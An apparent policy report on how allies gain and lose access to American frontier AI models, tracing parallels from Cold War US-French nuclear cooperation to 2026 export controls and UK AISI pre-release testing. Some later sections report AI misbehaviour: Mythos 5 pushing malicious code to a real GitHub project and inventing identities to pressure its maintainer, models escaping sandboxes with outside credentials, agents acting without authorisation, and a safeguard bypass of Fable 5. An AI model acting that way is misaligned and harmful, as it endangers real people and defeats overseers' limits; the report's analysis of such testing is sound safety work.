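Warheads were more difficult because the Atomic Energy Act restricted sharing design information. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the American solution in 1989, after interviewing more than 100 former officials. He called it "negative guidance". French scientists would explain what they were doing or planning, and the Americans would tell them whether they were on the right track. Kissinger said in 1973 that the Americans could "critique what you are doing" and say, "That's the wrong way."

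Negative guidance could convey a great deal, because an expert who rules out two of three designs has shown the listener which one to build. At a meeting in September 1973, the French defence minister, Robert Galley, said his first priority was help choosing between three designs for the primary, the part of a warhead that explodes first. According to the American record of the meeting, attached to Scowcroft's *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* (1973), France was willing to show the Americans all its atomic data in return. Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy, thought this advice would save France more time and money than anything else it had requested. Negative guidance got round a legal limit, but it would still have been help with capability.

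How much negative guidance the Americans gave is uncertain, and Ullman's interviewees admitted that nobody really knew what the scientists told each other over lunch. Former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing also mentioned negative guidance in his memoirs, according to WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*. In 1975 Kissinger advised President Gerald Ford to set aside French requests that would need congressional approval, including help with warhead design (*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*). Ullman's sources thought that nuclear cooperation was probably most intense later, under President Jimmy Carter.

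Ullman argued that the programme almost certainly broke American law. The government denied this and said the cooperation followed a 1961 agreement, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. France confirmed the help but insisted its force did not depend on foreign technology.

Kissinger also used the programme as leverage. On 9 August 1973, the day he told Nixon he was cutting off intelligence to Britain, he discussed with the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, how to make Galley "drool" for nuclear help without giving him anything for a while. He hoped rivalry between France and Britain would keep Europe from uniting against the United States. When France and the United States fell out over the Middle East war that October, talks on Galley's new requests stalled, but existing help continued.

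### Sharing safety without sharing weapons

The two countries also held separate talks on nuclear safety from June 1972. The talks could not begin without the support of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, so Pentagon and State Department officials first won over its chairman, Senator John Pastore.

One subject of the talks was the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. American officials could explain the principles of these locks but not the details. Someone who knows the principles can design a lock for their own weapons. The details of an American lock might also reveal how the weapon around it worked, or how a thief could defeat the lock. *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris* (1971) relayed the terms of the talks, which excluded weapon-design data and a second category of restricted information that covered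 some safety and storage matters. The Wilson Center finds signs of a loophole that would have let officials share some information in the second category.

The United States wanted these talks because a French nuclear accident would have been a disaster for everyone, and because American officials expected to learn more about the French arsenal. France would have to reveal something about its weapons to describe its safety problems.

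The distinction between safety and capability became even less clear in 1975, when Kissinger, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, extended the safety talks to underground testing, partly to persuade France to stop testing in the atmosphere. Moving the tests underground would improve safety by reducing radioactive fallout. But the directive also allowed American advice that would make the French underground programme more effective, and better tests help a country build better weapons. The directive excluded weapon-design data, and Ford refused to let the Americans test French devices, but these limits only reduced the help to French capability.

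The 1958 agreement allowed the United States and Britain to exchange designs, so their arrangement did not require such a strict separation. Safety-only cooperation suited a partner that Washington wanted to help but either trusted less than Britain or could not legally treat the same way.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI researchers often look to nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that do so and found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because the differences can make it clear that a policy that worked for one would fail for the other.

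As with AI today, the United States in 1946 needed its partners' help less than they needed American help, and it could change its mind about sharing. Secrecy also creates similar difficulties. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz discusses, concludes from Soviet spying on the wartime project that even very tight security would not keep rival AI developers far behind. A president's secret promise about AI access could also fail, as the Hyde Park promise did, if the officials or legislators who later decide the matter have never heard of it.

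In AI, too, safety knowledge overlaps with knowledge that improves capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research can advance a partner's capabilities and expose sensitive information. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also more useful to an army. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the history of permissive action links to make the same point, and suggests that incident reporting and risk-management procedures may be safer subjects for cooperation than technical work. Both publications are about rivals, and allies can usually share more, but the French talks show that allies face the same problem.

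Ownership is an important difference between the nuclear case and AI. The McMahon Act gave the American government control of the country's nuclear materials and plants, so Britain had only one supplier to persuade. An AI company may want an ally's business, which gives the ally a supporter that Attlee lacked. But a promise between governments does not by itself oblige the company to supply anything.

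AI models are also much easier to copy than bombs. Penney understood a great deal about the bomb in 1947, but Britain still needed reactors, uranium and more than five years before it could test one. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only suitable computers to run the model. Hatz notes that this danger has no direct nuclear equivalent.

In 1946 Congress could stop new nuclear information from reaching Britain, but British scientists still knew what they had learned while helping to build the bomb at Los Alamos. An AI supplier that switches off remote access takes away more, because a ministry that uses an American model for years may learn very little about how to train one.

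## Model access and how it can be withdrawn

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep them from foreigners. The controls lasted 18 days. An ally's losses in a shutdown like this depend on how it was using the model and what it can keep afterwards.

### Four levels of access

Most people use a model over the internet, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer can end this access within hours. A cloud company that resells the model can cut off its own customers just as fast, and a government can order either company to do so. Users keep the text and code the model has already produced, and can usually switch to another model.

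Switching is harder for an organisation that doesn't know where it is using the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the June shutdown, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to look for sales platforms and coding tools that might be calling the suspended models in the background. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Mayur Upadhyaya, head of the technology company APIContext, said some automated systems always used the newest model and stopped working.

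Developers usually run the public version of a model behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests but also much legitimate security work. Anthropic therefore gives vetted defenders a less restricted model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The developer chooses the members and can remove one without affecting the others. The US government can also decide who is included, as it did on 26 June. A defender that loses access keeps its knowledge of the flaws it has found and the repairs it has made, but the benefit fades as its programmers introduce new flaws.

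Testers such as UK AISI may examine a model before its release, sometimes with its safeguards turned off. Developers mostly give this access voluntarily, so they can withdraw it immediately or exclude a tester from the next model. The EU AI Office has a legal right to evaluate models, but RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term.

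A tester that loses access to a model can still use its methods, but its results soon go out of date because developers keep changing the safeguards. For example, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 during the June shutdown, so the version that returned in July was not quite the same as the one outsiders had tested before the launch.

A supplier can't switch off a model for a user that holds the weights, but it can refuse to provide the next version. A government can also forbid passing copies on. The June order covered transfers of the models from one foreign country to another and within a single country, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

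Anthropic's customers never see its weights, so an ally that wants this much control generally has to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend running AI locally to protect against a "foreign kill switch", according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). But in their paper, which has not been peer reviewed, they warn that open-weight models are only a partial answer. The United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If it persuaded allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply of models and their fallback.

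### How one letter became a worldwide ban

Export controls limit what companies may send abroad without a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled source code to a French colleague in San Francisco counts as exporting it to France.

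A "foreign person" is broadly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The term also covers organisations incorporated elsewhere.

BIS can impose a control quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement starts immediately, without the public consultation that precedes many new rules, as the American legal publication Lawfare explained. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The June order had no interagency review, so the State Department, which has to deal with the allies afterwards, had no formal chance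 to stop it.

The letter to Anthropic relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

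It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export if nobody transferred the underlying technology or source code. Those opinions are still on its website. Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators think BIS doesn't have that power yet.

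Commerce could reply that access lets a foreign laboratory copy much of a model's ability through distillation, in which the laboratory sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this reply weak because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though programmers can, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code.

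These arguments were little help to anyone who had just lost access. On 18 June, members of Congress asked in a letter whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. An order that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a court or committee has dealt with it.

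### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic announced Mythos in April but at first limited access to Glasswing members because the model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. About 200 organisations, including the US government, had access to this early version, Mythos Preview. On 9 June the company released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

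Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

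Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, quoting a Bloomberg story). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

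The British government spent the weekend asking Washington for an exemption. By Tuesday, Koopman (2026) had reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* that the White House was about to refuse. A source had told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, and officials had indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for particular allies. A day later, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) described the refusal as settled, but it relied on the same unnamed source. Washington doesn't seem to have published a formal answer, though in practice Britain got no exemption.

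On 26 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter that let it supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

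The second letter also exempted the listed organisations' foreign employees, so a British engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 while the British government could not. By then, access depended more on a user's employer than on their nationality, and Washington had not approved any allied agency.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

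### What remained restricted

News reports differ on what the 30 June decision changed, and Commerce's letters and Anthropic's statements do not support two of the accounts. Some reports say the decision lifted the controls on Fable 5 alone. SC Media UK reported that Fable 5 returned after Anthropic had introduced "a nationality-verification regime".

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter of 30 June that it no longer needed a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models", including for deemed exports. Anthropic therefore no longer had a legal reason to check anyone's nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the model would be available "to users globally" and did not mention nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology publisher, had reported in June that Fable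 5 was already back, with nationality-based controls in some versions of the story, but withdrew the report because it could not substantiate it.

Mythos 5 remained restricted in practice, but no longer because of export licensing. Anthropic had restored access for the approved American organisations and was still working with the government to extend it to other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. On 1 July the company added a note that access to both models was "now restored", which probably caused some of the confusion.

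| Period in 2026 | Licence needed to supply foreigners | Users of Fable 5 | Users of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | No | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | Yes, for both models | None | None |
| 26–30 June | Yes, with an exception for foreign staff of listed organisations using Mythos 5 and of Anthropic itself | None | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | No | General public | Approved American organisations at first |

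An informal restriction may be worse for an ally than a legal one. In June, the British government knew which department to lobby, but by July a foreign agency without Mythos 5 could not easily tell whether Anthropic, the White House or its own paperwork was causing the delay. Anthropic had promised to work with the US government on how it releases current and future models, and Commerce could bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

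### Who lost access and who kept it

UK AISI almost certainly lost any access it still had to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic removed both models for all users and mentioned no exception for testers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank, also includes foreign safety institutes among the bodies that the American restrictions affected. It is less clear whether the institute was still using either model on 12 June, since it had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch and that testing was over.

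The Commerce letter's licence requirement named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, not the older Mythos Preview. UK AISI had been among the early testers of Mythos Preview, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Cisco and the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

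Both of those companies are American, and two cases out of about 200 can't show how Anthropic treated its foreign users. Anthropic did not publish its criteria. UK AISI may have kept Mythos Preview throughout June or lost that too.

### The EU's longer wait

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its offer of access to Mythos before it had a working connection. Anthropic met the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and invited ENISA to use the model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the plan on 1 June. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that an ENISA official had confirmed the agency had no active access yet, and that the EU still had to set up a secure way of using the model.

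The two sides were also still discussing how much access Anthropic would get to European systems when EU bodies used Mythos. After the directive, ENISA learned that it would not get access to Mythos after all. On 10 September, the Commission announced that the agency now had Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, and it got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

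The directive was in force for only 18 of the 101 days between the Bloomberg report and the Commission's announcement, so it can't directly explain most of the delay. It may have had a longer indirect effect, because Anthropic was still consulting Washington about foreign partners after the controls ended. The EU's unfinished security arrangements may also have contributed to the delay. OpenAI's much faster handover suggests these were not an obstacle by September, though they could have been in July.

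European pressure might have helped ENISA get access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament had called for it, and on 2 August the AI Act's obligations for the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that the Commission has not said whether this pressure made a difference. Nor has anyone said which safeguards were active on the version ENISA received, which matters a great deal to a tester. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

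### GPT-5.6 and restriction by request

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of "trusted partners". The US government had asked for this limit, and OpenAI had told it who the partners were. Bloomberg put their number at 20, according to the technology site The Stack. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began a general release on 9 July, after the Trump administration approved it.

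OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners" who needed them. OpenAI accepted the limit as the quickest route to a wider release.

A presidential order of 2 June had created a voluntary system for such cases. Developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose which partners would get it early. The June directive gave developers a strong reason to volunteer. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the new process.

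A request of this sort harms an ally less than a sudden cut-off, because no ministry has built anything around a model it has never used. It is also harder to contest. The government had imposed no licence requirement on GPT-5.6, so an ally had no legal order to seek an exemption from.

### Washington's reasons and the objections

The US government feared that someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards and get the hacking ability of Mythos 5, since the two share the same underlying model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026).

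American officials also blamed Anthropic's response. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that a senior White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Kessler, asked in Congress whether the order followed a call from Amazon's chief executive, replied that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

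Anthropic argued that the Amazon technique was far too minor to justify a recall. The technique got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all succeeded, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. If that is right, Chinese intelligence did not need Fable 5 for that task.

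Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but some outsiders supported it. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order was taking tools away from defenders. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the American testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that assesses such risks.

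The government's case is stronger if the Amazon report was a sign of wider danger. Anthropic had admitted that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. Officials who had just seen one safeguard fail could reasonably wonder whether others would too. But they have published no technical evidence of a wider failure, and 18 days later they allowed Fable 5 back with a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

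Fear of diversion also does little to explain how allies were treated. A hostile intelligence service can easily reach a public model, but UK AISI is a known government body with a record of handling such models. Commerce was prepared to trust more than 100 American organisations by 26 June. It left America's closest intelligence partner to wait with everyone else, though it may simply have dealt with domestic users first.

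Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases but objected to the lack of a transparent process set out in law. Allied politicians were more concerned about the effect on their own countries. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a wake-up call for countries that depend on foreign technology.

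### The doubts it raised among allies

The episode mainly gave allies reason to doubt the continuity of American policy. In less than three weeks, the Commerce Department banned foreign use of both models, made an exception for one of them and then dropped the ban, each time in a letter to a single company. In the final letter, it kept open the possibility of another ban. Even a government that was sure of American goodwill would have found it hard to plan around these changes, and it could not yet rely on the "trusted partners" scheme that G7 countries discussed that month.

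Allies had weaker grounds for doubting American intentions. In 1973 Kissinger cut off intelligence to make Britain change its behaviour, but in June 2026 nobody seems to have asked the allies for anything, and American customers lost the models too. The order was closer to the cancellation of Skybolt, which Washington chose for its own reasons and which hurt an ally. The all-American list of 26 June is more troubling, because officials had had two weeks to think about allies and still left them out.

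Whether the order also showed incompetence depends on how serious the bypass was. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government withdrew a model from the whole world over something a small, older model could do. Allies would then have reason to doubt how well Washington judges AI risks, including those they report to it.

The risk of losing access could affect what allied testers are willing to share. Amazon's researchers found a flaw in a model, the US government learned of it, and within days nobody could use the model. A British tester who finds a similar flaw in an American model now has to consider that warning Washington might lead to Britain losing access. The tester might prefer to tell only the developer, or to wait until the developer has a fix before telling Washington.

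## Testing models before release and warning allies of incidents

An ally can test an American AI model for dangers itself or wait for someone else to warn it. Britain has relied mainly on testing. Australia learned in September 2026 that a warning can be slow to arrive.

### How a foreign tester gets a model

UK AISI has no power to demand models, so it asked for them, and the leading companies agreed. In 2024 it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The American institute signed its own testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). These agreements were memoranda with no legal force. The American institute planned to work with UK AISI when giving the companies feedback.

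Britain also reached an agreement with Anthropic in February 2025. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* describes it as a partnership to realise AI's opportunities, with a focus on responsible development. Anthropic still withheld a model about a year and a half later.

SecureBio, a private organisation that tests models for biological dangers, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI supplied several variants. One had the full public safeguards, another lacked the separate classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, and a third lacked both those classifiers and the safeguards built into the model.

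SecureBio sent OpenAI its first findings after four days. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused to help evade biosecurity screening. The variants with full safeguards always refused, so this fault mattered only if the outer layer of protection failed. OpenAI still fixed it, and the updated variant refused every request in that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

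A developer may publish some of UK AISI's findings in its system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on the institute's tests of the model's alignment and monitorability (roughly, how well people can detect what a model is doing). The institute publishes other results itself, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses them to advise companies and public bodies.

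### What the British tests have found

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing. AISI had not planted any weakness for the models to find, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both models obtained their target, a scrambled administrator password, in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

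The models had some advantages a real attacker would lack. Nobody was defending the network, and a badly configured router let them reach protected services more easily than the institute had intended. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still called the result a significant step up, and the NCSC urged British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

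American agencies also defend Windows networks, so the result should be useful to them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The institute's findings about Mythos 5 were more awkward for the developer. In July 2026, in what seems to have been one of the institute's own tests, the model failed to get protected information out of a simulated network. It then submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model carried on even when testers told it that the target was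 a real person with no connection to the test.

Anthropic then replayed the episode from a particular point. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This showed that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to such behaviour, which a single incident could not have done.

By November Anthropic was reporting progress on a related fault, in which models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox meant to contain them. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the British findings, since Anthropic had also been investigating its own incidents.

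### The American preview

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a voluntary preview of AI models that can start up to 30 days before their release. The US government gets access before any other "trusted partner". A classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

RUSI objects mainly to this secrecy, because outsiders cannot see the criteria and there is no public account of what the access involves. An ally therefore cannot tell whether a particular model falls under the order, or when its own testers might get access.

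Letting US agencies test a model first can shut out a foreign tester even if nobody forbids the company to share it. SecureBio took 18 days from receiving GPT-6.2 Astra to delivering its final report. Suppose a company has a model ready 30 days before launch and US agencies spend three weeks testing it. A foreign tester that has to wait would get only nine days, unless the company postponed the launch and risked letting a rival launch first.

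### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first major model the institute had not received before release, and that comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports testing by METR, an American non-profit. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

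OpenAI, by contrast, let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

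On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced the next day that the institute would keep its access. The often-quoted figure of 17 days matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the request probably lasted longer. The reversal came 40 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

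Britain seems to be allowed to receive models again, but not entitled to them. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that American developers can give Britain early access without going against the administration, but does not suggest that they must. Neither government appears to have published written terms, so it is unclear whether US agencies still test models first, how long they may take, or whether Britain can count on getting versions without safeguards.

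The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the reversal, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan credited a summit with King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together, according to The Next Web's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). Britain would struggle to arrange a similar summit for every new model. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Narayan was "very confident" the institute could test the latest generation, but he would not promise that the arrangement was permanent.

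| Model | Release in 2026 | UK AISI testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Unclear, but the institute had tested it by 1 December |

The first good evidence that access had resumed was UK AISI's testing of the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, has a section on those tests.

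The evidence from OpenAI is weaker. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), and the institute published its Zero Energy results two weeks later. OpenAI presumably cooperated, because the institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards disabled, but the institute could have received that version after the launch.

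### Why Washington wanted Britain to wait

A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems before companies shared new models with partners. The concern is reasonable because a model that can find flaws in common software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them. The government that gets the model first can repair its own networks first. UK AISI's safety record might also have worried Washington, since agents in its tests had acted against real people that summer, but the official did not mention this, and American companies had had similar accidents.

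Security does not fully explain why Britain had to wait. The institute could have tested the models at the same time as US agencies, and it was an unlikely source of attacks on American networks. The official also gave a reason based on ownership: "Because they're American companies".

British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift. The word "protectionist" fits poorly, since UK AISI sells no models and withholding one from it protects no American company from competition. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues more convincingly that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a British-led network of testing institutes could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

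The timing somewhat supports McBride's argument. In the week of Politico's report, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations promoting UK AISI for a leading role in AI regulation. He called for global standards, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. But Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, and a settled policy of excluding foreign testers would probably have lasted longer.

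In early September, one could also think that the decision was Anthropic's own. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI had just submitted one of its own models. The Next Web suggested waiting for Anthropic's next frontier model. If UK AISI received that model before release, Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception.

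Mythos 5.2 passed that test, but the White House had changed its policy by then, so the result does not show what Anthropic would have done on its own. Anthropic had said at the launch of Mythos 5.1 that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad, which makes a purely private decision unlikely.

A loosely enforced policy that US agencies review new models first probably explains most of what happened. It fits the June order and the official's claim that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". It is also compatible with the British tests of GPT-6 Astra, if US agencies had finished their review early enough. Britain's continued lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in late September is harder to explain. After the June directive, Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to avoid upsetting Washington, but it has not explained its decision.

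### Whether testers soften their findings

A tester that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient with it. The tester might omit an embarrassing result, understate it or withhold it until after the launch. Since September, UK AISI has also had reason to worry about displeasing the White House.

The institute's publications show little sign of this. In August 2026 it reported that agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions in its tests. The damaging review of Mythos 5 came out on 23 October, only 11 days after Narayan announced that access would continue. In December the institute called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

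The institute has also been open about its own failures. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the summer incident. It then tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests in real time before resuming most testing around the start of October.

There is also no good evidence that companies punish testers for criticism. The timing of Anthropic's decision looks suspicious, because it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute within weeks of the August findings, but it also withheld the model from everyone else outside the United States. The institute had criticised OpenAI's agents as well, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6 Astra.

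However, outsiders can't see what the institute decided not to publish. Anthropic took part in the October review of its own model, which made the replays possible but may also have given the company some influence over the wording. The Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra appeared almost three months after that model's release, too late to affect the release. The delay may be innocent, because the network took months to build and responsible testers often give a developer time to fix a fault before publishing. But a tester afraid of losing access might wait just as long and give the same explanation.

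British ministers and officials have been more careful than the testers. Officials complained to the Financial Times about protectionism, but the Cabinet Office's public statement stressed that the institute worked closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This is some evidence that dependence on American companies affects what the British government will say in public. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory.

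### What the EU can demand

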